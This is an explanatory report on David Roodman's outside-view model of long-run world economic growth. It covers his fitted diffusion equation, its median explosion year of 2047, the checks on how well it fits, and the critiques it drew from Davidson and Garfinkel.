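# Roodman's outside-view estimate of long-run changes in world economic growth

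## What question did Roodman ask, and from what data?

World output grew slowly for most of human history, faster after people took up farming, and much faster after the industrial revolution. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), asked whether growth could change that much again, by speeding up, slowing down or turning negative. He relied only on the historical record. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a random-growth model to twelve thousand years of estimated world output. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite, with a median year of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, though he doesn't expect infinite output.

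### Exponential and superexponential growth

Roodman studies gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. He measures it in 1990 dollars, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Each steady growth rate implies a doubling time, which is about 70 years at 1% a year and about 20 years at 3.5%. GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, from $37 trillion to $74 trillion.

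Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. An economy that grows 1% a year, for example, doubles about every 70 years.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 1% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to output, so that it grows 2% a year at twice the size and 4% at four times the size. The first doubling takes 50 years, compared with about 70 at a constant 1%. The second takes 25 years and the third 12.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 100 years, and output becomes infinite in year 100. In Roodman's work, "explosion" means reaching infinite output in finite time, which the equation does but no real economy could.

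One short formula covers both patterns. If *y* is output, then

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *s* sets the general pace and *B*, the scale effect, fixes how strongly growth responds to size. With *B* at zero the growth is exponential. The example above has *B* equal to 1. Any value above zero leads to infinity at some finite date, with a smaller *B* making the doubling times shrink more gradually, and a value below zero gives growth that slows as the economy gets bigger.

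*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion article, plots GWP against the years remaining until 2047, with both on logarithmic scales. Superexponential growth of this kind forms a straight line on such a chart. The data follow the line so closely that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. Log scales make large deviations look small, so the chart alone proves little, but it does show why a single accelerating curve is a serious candidate for describing the whole record.

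### Inside and outside views

Roodman frames the exercise with a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People take an inside view when they forecast from the particulars of the case at hand, and an outside view when they forecast from how similar cases turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen might add up the time for plumbing, tiling and wiring and expect the job to take six weeks. If they asked their neighbours how long their kitchens took, the answer might well be three months. Roodman credits Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with the finding that forecasts get more accurate when people add the outside view to the inside one. Project managers and forecasters of current affairs have since adopted the practice.

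Roodman tests the inside view that world economic growth will converge this century to 2.5% a year or less. This view combines separate estimates of growth in population and in income per head. World population was growing about 1% a year when Roodman wrote, and even the United Nations' high projection shows that rate falling to 0.7% by 2100. Income per head in the United States, long one of the richest economies, has grown 1.7% a year on average since 1820. Other countries have grown faster, but mostly while catching up with the leaders, and Japan slowed down once it had caught up. Together, the 0.7% and 1.7% rates imply total growth of 2.4% a year, a marked slowdown from the roughly 3.7% a year at which GWP grew between 2000 and 2019.

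The outside view is harder to set up here than for kitchen projects, because there is only one world economy, with one past. Roodman therefore treats successive stretches of history as the cases and asks how growth has tended to change at each level of output. These cases are not independent, and all come from an economy no larger than today's, so "base rate" is a looser term here than in project management. Roodman thinks the useful part is the tension between the outside and inside views, and he doesn't claim that the outside view should take precedence.

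### Earlier attempts

The formula above comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper about population that the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. As Roodman retells the argument, exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two villages each grow 1% a year, their combined population also grows 1% a year. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Both effects depend on the number of people, so the growth rate should too.

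The three fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population covering two thousand years. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the fit implied that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. Population would become infinite on November 13, 2026.

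That Friday has now passed. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's fine print gave an error of five and a half years on either side. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat" that would keep the population in check.

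The joke excuses the date but not the curve, which Roodman inherits. The formula had fitted two millennia of data, but by Shendruk's comparison it matched real population only until the 1990s, a few decades after publication. Population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the rate has since halved. Roodman concedes that this should make any forecaster humble. He responds that growth in total output has slowed less than growth in population, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up, and that other slowdowns in history ended in a burst of innovation. He also grants that the remaining room for catching up is limited.

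In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population record to a million years and, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, gave the equation an economic basis. In Kremer's model, more people come up with more ideas, which improve technology and raise output. As long as income per head stays near subsistence, the extra output supports more people, who come up with still more ideas. Kremer fitted the growth rates between successive population estimates up to 1960 and put *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. At that value, each doubling takes less than half as long as the one before. Stopping at 1960 makes the fit look better, because the worldwide fall in fertility began soon afterwards. Roodman follows Kremer more closely than anyone else except Lee, but objects to Kremer's treatment of chance, which adds a random error to each observed growth rate and ignores how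 a shock in one year changes growth in all later years. For example, a plague that halves a population also leaves fewer inventors to speed up growth over the next century. Roodman wanted a model in which such effects carry forward.

In 2000 Robin Hanson, also an economist, studied output instead of population and used a different model. It treats GWP over two million years as a sum of exponential modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. All the modes were present from the start, but the faster ones began so small that they took a long time to become noticeable. Toolmaking dominated first, then farming, then industry. Hanson used the pattern of past modes to project another, with a doubling time measured in days.

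In Hanson's model, growth within an era is steady, and forecasters have to worry about the jump to the next era. On a single superexponential curve, growth keeps accelerating, and the revolutions are deviations from the trend. A century of fairly steady growth is therefore normal between jumps in Hanson's model but an anomaly on the single curve. The two models differ less over the very long run because, as Roodman points out, an endless series of ever faster growth modes would also reach infinity.

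### Building the GWP series

Roodman chose output over population because he considers it the better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. He compiled figures back to one million BCE but prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, because the older figures are especially conjectural and reach back past the emergence of language, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before language, an innovation such as a new way of making a handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants did.

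No one recorded world output for nearly all of this period, so Roodman estimates it by multiplying estimates of population and average income per person. The population figures up to 1400 CE come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those from 1500 to 2010 come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. United Nations figures complete the series. Published population histories rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman notes, their authors have largely copied or adjusted one another's figures.

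Roodman sets income for 10,000 BCE and earlier at $400 per person per year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For four million people, that makes a total of $1.6 billion. For later income, he uses Maddison's world averages for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and at closer intervals after that, and he extends the series from 2010 to 2019 with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund.

Roodman interpolates income between the early anchor years by assuming that it moved in proportion to population, with both measured in logarithms. For example, population rose from 265 million in 1000 to 438 million in 1500, and by 1200, at 360 million, it had covered about 61% of that rise in log terms. Income rose from $453 to $625 over the same period, so the estimate for 1200 is $551, which is 61% of the way through that rise in log terms. The method gives an awkward result for the fourteenth century.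 Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the land, but Roodman's world figure falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

Selected years from the series look like this, with average growth since the row above worked out from the GWP column:

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per head (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Growth per year since previous row |
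| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.07% |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.3% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.7% |

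The table shows growth accelerating over the long run, although it dropped in the first millennium CE and has been slightly lower since 2000 than in the half-century before. Most of the early growth in output came from population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population grew about 110-fold, while income per head rose by little more than half. After 1820, income per head grew more than population, rising 14-fold while population rose sevenfold. So for most of its length, Roodman's series contains much the same information that von Foerster and Kremer used, and any new evidence it offers about the future comes largely from the last two centuries.

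Roodman takes error ranges from HYDE, a historical database used in climate modelling. Its compilers put the uncertainty at ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Taken literally, the ±100% range puts GWP in 10,000 BCE between zero and $3.2 billion. The compilers don't say how confident they are that the true values fall inside the ranges, so the ranges are closer to informed guesses than to statistical margins. Roodman converts them into weights that make the oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

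### Versions of the report

Roodman published *Modeling the Human Trajectory* on 15 June 2020, with links to the data, the code and a draft of the technical paper, on which he invited comments. He posted the technical paper on the preprint server arXiv on 9 May 2026 (Roodman 2026) and does not appear to have explained the timing in public. The cover is still dated 15 June 2020 and the data still end in 2019, so the median year of 2047 is not a new estimate and does not reflect anything that has happened to the world economy in the 2020s.

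Roodman did change the abstract for the 2026 posting. He opened the 2020 abstract with broad questions about the human past and acknowledged that the model fits poorly both the growth surge of the 19th century and the stable growth of recent decades. He also explained that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up. The 2026 abstract begins with Kahneman and Tversky and presents the paper as a test of the 2.5% forecast. The warnings about fit and resources now appear only in the body of the paper, so anyone who reads just the newer abstract will see the 2047 date without them.

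## How does the model produce its odds of an explosion?

The model builds on the formula growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*, where *Y* now stands for GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. Roodman adds slow depreciation and random shocks to the formula. He then fits the resulting equation to the GWP series and calculates the probability that output has become infinite by any given date.

### Why a positive scale effect leads to infinity

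The step that makes the model solvable also explains where the infinity comes from. Instead of following output itself, follow

*X* = *Y*^(−*B*)

which is 1 divided by *Y*^*B*. When *B* is above zero, *X* shrinks as output grows, and infinite output corresponds to *X* = 0.

An economy growing at the rate *s* × *Y*^*B* adds *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*) to its output each year. By the chain rule of calculus, each unit added to *Y* changes *X* by −*B* × *Y*^(−*B*−1). Multiply the two and the powers of *Y* cancel, so that *X* changes by −*B* × *s* a year. In other words, *X* falls by the same amount every year, however big the economy gets, and it therefore reaches zero on a definite date. The wait is *X* divided by *B* × *s*, which is the same as

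years to infinity = 1 / (*B* × *g*)

where *g* is the current growth rate. With *B* equal to 1 and growth at 1% a year, the wait is 100 years, as in the earlier example of halving doubling times. With *B* at 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate, it is about 180 years.

Roodman's colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, a much weaker condition than infinite output. With *B* at 0.55, the formula above puts growth over 30% only in about the last six years before output becomes infinite.

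### The full equation

So far the formula leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman's full equation is

d*Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1+*B*) + *δ* × *Y*) d*t* + *σ* × √(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

Here d*Y* is the change in output over a very short time d*t*. The part in brackets is the drift, the predictable part of the change. Its first term is the self-reinforcing growth already described, which Roodman interprets as society reinvesting some of its output in whatever makes it productive. The second term, with *δ* (delta), is a constant percentage gain or loss. A negative *δ* means depreciation, as when machines wear out or people forget skills.

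The last part represents chance. *W* is a continuous random walk, known as a Wiener process, whose changes over *t* years average zero and have a variance of *t*. The typical random movement over a century is therefore only ten times that over a year. The constant *σ* (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes *Y*, which affects later growth. Mathematicians call an equation of this type a diffusion.

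The square root determines how the shocks scale with the size of the economy. Roodman chose that scaling to keep the equation solvable and acknowledges that it may misrepresent how random economic history has been.

With this scaling, the switch from *Y* to *X* still works. It gives

d*X* = (*b* × *X* + *c*) d*t* + √(2 × *a* × *X*) d*W*

in which *a* = *σ*²*B*²/2 measures the shocks, *b* = −*B* × *δ* carries the depreciation, and *c* = −*B* × *s* + *σ*²*B*(*B*+1)/2 is the steady pull on *X*. The first part of *c* is the constant fall derived above. The second part is there because shocks affect *X* unevenly: with *B* at 0.55, a 10% drop in output raises *X* by 6.0%, while a 10% gain lowers it by only 5.1%. Shocks that average out for output therefore push *X* up a little and delay the explosion.

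Financial economists know this equation for *X* as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. William Feller solved it in 1951. His solution is an exact formula for the probability of each value of *X* at each later date. Most random equations have no such formula, so researchers have to simulate them.

The solution also requires a rule for what happens when *X* hits zero. A path (one possible history of output) can either stay there or bounce back. Roodman fitted both versions, and the one where paths stay at zero matched the data better. In that version, the probability of an explosion by a given date is the share of paths that have reached zero by then.

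### Why use a diffusion?

The first two values in the gross world product (GWP) series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart, so the model has to treat long and short gaps consistently.

Kremer's method, which fits growth rates by least squares, doesn't treat time gaps of different lengths consistently. Suppose growth over five years equals the formula's prediction plus a random error. Applying that rule twice gives a ten-year prediction in which the first error changes the starting point for the second five years. Kremer's method treats the ten years as a single step with a single error, which implies a different spread of outcomes. In a diffusion, every gap is a sum of the same tiny steps, so the same model applies to gaps of nine years and 5,000 years. The compounding also makes very high outcomes more likely, because a random early boost speeds up all later growth.

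Randomness made the timing of an explosion vary widely in the model but left an explosion almost certain. Roodman had also hoped it would soften the paradox of infinite output by making an explosion possible but not inevitable. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still hadn't by 5000 CE. Under the preferred fit, the chance of never exploding from a 10,000 BCE start is about 1 in 6 billion, and the median explosion year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

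Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories to see how much precision the diffusion adds. He assumed that his preferred fit, with *B* at 0.552, was true, and simulated the economy from an output of $1.6 billion in steps of a tenth of a year, until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He dropped histories that ended lower than they began and sampled the rest at 36 dates, spaced like those in the real data. The number of histories is 10,000 in the paper's main text but 1,000 in a footnote.

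Kremer's method gave estimates of *B* with a standard deviation of 0.136 and an average error of +0.019, while the diffusion method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and an average error close to zero. Roodman notes that theory guarantees this result, because the artificial data came from the same equation that the diffusion method assumes. The test therefore shows how much precision the method gains if the equation is right, but not whether the equation is right.

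### The preferred fit

Roodman estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed history most probable. The exact solution gives the probability of each GWP figure after the first, based on the previous figure and the time between them. The fit combines these probabilities, with less weight on the uncertain ancient data. The preferred fit uses 36 GWP figures, and so 35 probabilities.

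| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale effect, *B* | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| Pace of self-reinforcing growth, *s* | 1.47 × 10^−4 | 0.58 × 10^−4 |
| Depreciation, *δ* (per year) | −0.34 × 10^−4 | 1.27 × 10^−4 |
| Size of shocks, *σ* | 4.57 × 10^−3 | 0.92 × 10^−3 |
| Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | 2047 | 8 years |
| Chance of no eventual explosion, starting from 2019 | 8.4 × 10^−70 | 4.0 × 10^−68 |

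The estimate of *B* is 11 standard errors above zero, so within this model growth almost certainly speeds up as output rises. With *B* at 0.552, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Estimated depreciation is too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

At the output level of 10,000 BCE, the values of *s* and *σ* imply self-reinforcing growth of about 0.02% a year, with random year-to-year variation of around 0.5 percentage points. At the 2019 level, they imply growth of about 7% a year, with variation of around 10 points. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, and annual growth in Roodman's series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950.

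The equation calculates growth only from the size of the economy, not from how fast it has recently been growing. This greatly affects the predicted date of an explosion, because under the simple formula without shocks, 7.1% growth leads to infinity in about 25 years and 3.7% growth in about 49.

### Where 2047 comes from

The median date follows from three published numbers and the size of the economy in 2019. The intermediate steps and the ranges below are this report's own calculations, using rounded estimates and the formula in the appendix of Roodman's paper. The main text's version is not used because it has *Y* where it should have *X*.

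Two of the numbers describe how *X* moves. The paper's table gives the natural logarithm of *a* as −12.66, so *a* is about 3.18 × 10^−6. It also gives *ν* (nu), which equals *c*/*a* − 1, as −23.78. *ν* compares the steady pull on *X* with the shocks, and a large negative value means that the pull towards zero dominates.

If depreciation is negligible, the wait until explosion is

*X* / (*a* × *G*)

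where *G* is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve over the positive numbers, with its shape parameter set to 23.78. A high draw means a lucky history and an early explosion. For the median date:

1. GWP in 2019 was 73,640 (in billions), so *X* is 73,640^(−0.552), or about 0.00206.
2. The median of the gamma distribution is about 23.45. Multiplied by *a*, that makes 7.45 × 10^−5.
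3. Dividing the first result by the second gives 27.6 years.

The explosion falls in early 2047, counting from mid-2019. Using more decimal places in *B* changes the time until the explosion to 27.8 years, and restoring depreciation adds about three days.

The rest of the odds also come from the gamma distribution. With the parameters fixed at their best estimates, 10% of paths explode by about 2041, about 70% by 2050, and 90% by about 2056. Roughly 1 in 200,000 still hasn't exploded by 2100.

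The range from 2041 to 2056 reflects luck after 2019, assuming the parameters are exactly right. It is separate from the standard error of eight years, which reflects how precisely 35 steps of history can determine the median and which Roodman turns into a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. A forecast from the model would need to include both sources of uncertainty, so it would be less certain than either range suggests.

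### What the 10^−69 figure measures

The same gamma distribution gives the chance of no eventual explosion, which is the probability of a draw below *b* × *X*/*a*. That threshold is about 0.012, while the median draw is 23.45, so the probability is a little under 10^−69.

In the fitted equation, a path that never explodes eventually decays towards zero output. Ignoring shocks, output explodes if it starts above $69 million a year, roughly what 170,000 people would produce at bare subsistence. Output in 2019 was about a million times larger. The 10^−69 chance of no explosion is therefore the chance that a run of extremely bad shocks shrinks the world economy about a million-fold before it explodes. Permanent growth of 2.5% a year is impossible in the model once *B* is above zero, so the model's evidence against steady growth is the estimate of *B*, and the 10^−69 adds nothing to it.

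The exponent is also very uncertain because it depends on *b*, the depreciation term in the equation for *X*. The estimate of *b* is 1.86 × 10^−5, with a standard error more than three times as large (6.87 × 10^−5). Raising *b* by one standard error, with everything else fixed, changes the chance of no explosion from about 10^−69 to about 10^−53. If *b* is zero or negative, which is quite consistent with the data, every path eventually explodes and the chance is exactly zero. Depreciation therefore has a large effect on these odds, though it moves the median explosion date by only three days. Explosion is nearly certain within the model in all these cases, but there is no reason to prefer an exponent of −69 to one of −53.

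None of these odds account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman says in a note that even the simulations that vary the parameters leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, and he describes explosion as all but inevitable only "in the mathematical world of the best-fit model". At most, the odds indicate a strong tendency for growth to accelerate. If there is even a 1% chance that growth stops following the equation and never takes off, the chance of no takeoff is at least 1%, about 10^67 times the model's figure.

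## How far can the odds be trusted?

Roodman checked how the odds change with different data and how well the equation fits, and he published both the successes and the failures. The long-run tendency for growth to speed up holds in most of these checks. The date of 2047 is much less certain, mainly because growth since 1960 has been slower than the equation predicts.

### Changing the data

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series, using two starting dates and, for the years after 1950, either annual data or one year per decade.

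| Start of data | Data after 1950 | *B* | Median explosion year | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 0.630 | 2041 | 7 years |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred fit) | One per decade | 0.552 | 2047 | 8 years |
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.518 | 2060 | 9 years |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.429 | 2073 | 14 years |

In all four versions, *B* is at least ten standard errors above zero, and a statistical test rejects constant exponential growth. The predicted date of the explosion depends more on how Roodman samples the last 70 years than on whether the data start a million years ago. Using annual data makes the date 19 or 26 years later, while changing where the data start moves it by 6 or 13 years.

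Roodman "mildly" prefers one figure per decade because annual figures may contain short cycles around a trend, which would bias *B* downwards. The worry is reasonable, but it also counts against the model, because a diffusion is supposed to handle gaps of any length between figures. If it described the economy well, adding the annual figures should mostly have made the estimates more precise.

Another problem with the million-year fits is that, with annual data after 1950, the fitted model implies a 98% chance that humanity never takes off from its starting point. Only one of 99 simulated histories takes off. Roodman suggests that we may live in one of the lucky histories, since nobody would be studying economic growth in the others. The alternative is that the model leaves out something important, and Roodman is sure it does.

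Errors in the ancient figures seem to matter less. Roodman reran the preferred fit after lowering every GWP figure in proportion to its uncertainty, and again after raising them all. This changed output in 10,000 BCE from $1.6 billion to about $0.6 billion or $4.3 billion, but the median year only moved to 2050 or 2043. However, shifting all the early figures in the same direction largely preserves the shape of the curve, so the test doesn't cover the case where one century's figure is too high and the next one's is too low.

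Roodman also tried an older GWP series by the economist Brad DeLong, which estimates ancient incomes differently. DeLong's series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there too for comparison. The median explosion year was 2022 with DeLong's data and 2031 with Roodman's. Roodman's figure is more worrying, because adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, delaying the projected explosion by almost as many years as had passed.

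The model gives very different dates for other quantities:

| Series | *B* | Median explosion year | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World population | 0.558 | 2175 | 48 years |
| GWP per head | 1.699 | 2028 | 5 years |
| French income per head | 0.945 | 2065 | 43 years |

Roodman uses France as a stand-in for the world's richest economies because its records go back a long way. Presumably, the population date is late because the fall in fertility shows up directly in that series.

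These dates can't all be right. If income per head became infinite in 2028, total output would too. The income fits are also poor. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated history under either fit reaches infinite income before 6600 BCE. Roodman argues that the equation suits total output better because a society can reinvest output to produce more output, which isn't true of income per head. That's a fair reason to ignore the 2028 date, but it leaves the 2047 date without support from the other series.

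### Where the model fits badly

To test the fit, Roodman checked where each GWP figure fell in the range that the model predicted from the previous figure. If a figure fell at the 90th percentile, the model had given output a 90% chance of being lower. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one should make the next no more or less likely to be high.

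The preferred fit passes the test for even spread (p = 0.489), though Roodman notes that this may only be because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. Both fits to annual data fail it. All four fits fail the test for independence. For the preferred fit, p = 0.007, so a correct model would produce such a strong pattern less than 1% of the time.

The percentiles climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, when the industrial revolution was pushing output above the model's predictions. From 1960 they fall at every step, as growth fails to accelerate as much as the equation requires. When Roodman repeated the exercise using only the data available before each date, both departures became more pronounced. The first departure isn't overwhelming by itself, since he found about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820 after fitting the model to data up to 1700. But the misses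 come in long runs, so a forecaster in 2019 who knew this would have expected the next few observations to be low as well.

Roodman reports a more reassuring statistic in his abstract, that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. This appears to refer to simulations that start in 10,000 BCE and spread out over thousands of years. Staying near the middle of such a wide range is a much easier test for the model than predicting each figure from the previous one.

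### The 7% problem

Davidson raised a related objection in 2021. Because the model ignores recent growth rates, its median prediction for growth in 2020 was about 7%, even though Roodman had fitted it to data through 2019.

The published parameters show why. With *s* at 1.47 × 10^−4 and output at $73,640 billion,

*s* × *Y*^*B* = 1.47 × 10^−4 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.071

or 7.1% a year. GWP actually grew 2.9% from 2018 to 2019. With growth of 3% instead, the simple formula for the years to infinity gives

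1 / (0.552 × 0.03) ≈ 60 years

which puts the explosion around 2080.

Davidson worked through the same problem for explosive growth (above 30% a year), which Roodman's model reaches in a median year of 2043. Growth has to double about four times to get from 2% to 30%. The early doublings take longest, and in the model, nearly two of them are already complete. When Davidson adjusted the model to start from growth of 3.5% in 2020, close to the recent world average, the median moved to about 2075. With a starting rate of 2%, closer to growth in the richest economies, it moved to 2110 or later.

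Davidson didn't claim that the adjusted models were better. They overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. But a forecaster who uses only the size of the economy has to assume growth will immediately return to the curve, and nothing in the record since 1960 suggests that it will.

### Growth since 2019

Seven more years of growth provide a small test on data Roodman didn't use. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, world output fell 2.7% in 2020, then grew 6.7% in 2021, 3.8% in 2022, 3.3% in 2023 and 3.4% in 2024. In October the IMF put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).

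Together these figures imply that output in 2026 is about 23% higher than in 2019, an average increase of 3.0% a year. Roodman's preferred parameters imply a median increase of about 70% over the same period. The pandemic explains only part of the gap, because growth since 2022 has averaged 3.4% a year, while the formula implies more than 7%.

Output this low doesn't refute the model, because the model's random shocks are so large. With the parameters at their best estimates, the model gives roughly a one-in-six chance of output this low or lower by 2026. A single such result would be unremarkable, but this one extends a run of lower-than-predicted results that began in 1960.

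Starting the same equation from 2026 output moves the median explosion date from 2047 to about 2051. The equation now predicts growth of 8% a year, so the gap between predicted and actual growth has widened since 2019. A full refit would probably make the date later still, since the new data would also lower the estimated tendency of growth to accelerate. In April the IMF projected growth of 3.1% for 2031.

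### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. He agreed that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. The speedup could equally have been a one-off change, after which growth settled at a new level.

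Much of Garfinkel's case is about the quality of the evidence. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman uses the same population atlas as Kremer for this period, so the criticism applies to the GWP series too. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, including studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to track population. He judged that the best-grounded datasets conflict at least weakly with steady acceleration.

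A single estimate in the GWP series can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. In Roodman's data, growth averages 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.08% over the next 1,500 years. But if output in 1 CE was 75% higher than Roodman's estimate, the top of its uncertainty range, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods, with no acceleration.

Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel was testing the wrong threshold. If the growth rate is proportional to size, *B* equals 1, as Kremer had roughly found, but any *B* above zero leads to infinity. Evidence against 1 is therefore not evidence against Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed, and acknowledged that his document had switched between the two definitions. But his doubts don't depend entirely on the higher threshold. When he fitted population growth up to 1700, he got a range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5,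 which includes zero. He modeled chance more simply than Roodman did, and put little weight on the result because he distrusted the data.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of the errors. Any curve fits any history if the errors can take any form, so a fair comparison must include how likely the observed errors are under each theory. This is a good argument for Roodman's approach, although his own model fails the test of independent errors. His formal comparison was also with constant exponential growth, which almost nobody believes describes the past 12,000 years. He didn't test Garfinkel's alternative, a few periods of steady growth with jumps between them, which is harder to beat.

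Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the same thread. He agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, but thought that dropping them would leave people relying mostly on their prior beliefs. He preferred a single noisy curve because a series of three exponentials needs more parameters and fits the centuries since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also produce rising growth after 1500, so the data from those centuries can't show which model is right. Part of the rise may also have come from a lucky accident, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

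By the end, the two sides agreed more about the future than about the past. Roodman called jumps in growth "quite plausible" and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all behind us. But he pointed out that Hanson's growth modes also lead to a forecast of another, faster mode. Garfinkel agreed that, depending on one's starting assumptions, two past jumps would make at least one future jump more likely than not. That forecast is still striking, but it has no date and its odds are far below 10^69 to 1.

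### Outside views from the last century

Forecasters who use only modern data predict much slower growth. In 2018, the economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus combined a survey of experts with a statistical model of slow movements in growth. Their median forecast was that world income per head would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is normal, that puts 95% of the probability between about −0.1% and 4.3%. Even growth at the top of this range for 90 years would make the average person 44 times richer, compared with about 6.5 times at the median.

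Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson modelled income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, projected it a century ahead, and also found very wide uncertainty. But neither statistical model lets growth rise with the size of the world economy, so neither can generate a runaway acceleration.

These are also outside views, but they use a different reference class. Either choice would have produced clearly wrong forecasts at some point in the past. In Roodman's series, output grew 0.13% a year between 1600 and 1700. Extrapolating from that century alone would have missed the growth of 1.4% a year between 1820 and 1913, more than ten times as fast. Forecasts that extrapolated the accelerating curve from 1960 would have been too high ever since.

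Roodman defends using the long record partly because economists have no simple theory of why growth should stay constant. Steady population growth could explain it by supplying a steadily growing number of inventors, but population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per head barely changed. Without a good explanation for the steady growth of the last century, it is unsafe to assume that it will continue. The modern record still seems the better guide to the next decade or two, because it has predicted recent growth far better. The long record is more useful for judging how much growth could change over a century or more.

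### What to make of infinite output

The simplest objection to Roodman's forecast is that infinite output is impossible, and Roodman agrees that it is. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that infinities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the equation has to stop applying around 2047, because something it leaves out will have become too important to ignore.

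Roodman acknowledges that his equation leaves out delays. It treats time as continuous, with each bit of output instantly reinvested and each invention instantly in use everywhere. This may be close enough when growth is 1% a year, but probably isn't when growth is 1% an hour. With realistic delays, output never becomes infinite, though it could still become enormous.

The larger economic model behind the equation also assumes that people divide output between consumption and investment by a set rule, however much the world changes. But people who saw an explosion or a collapse coming would presumably change their plans.

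Finally, the model omits a physical limit, since the economy runs on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman found that a fixed stock of natural resources slowed growth in his larger model but didn't prevent an explosion. He then let the stock regenerate slowly while economic activity used it up. Output still took off, about a thousand years earlier than before, but resources then ran down so quickly that output crashed to zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people would respond to the shortage. But the result shows that growth in a model can accelerate without output ever reaching infinity, so a prediction of infinite output is a poor reason to dismiss accelerating growth altogether.

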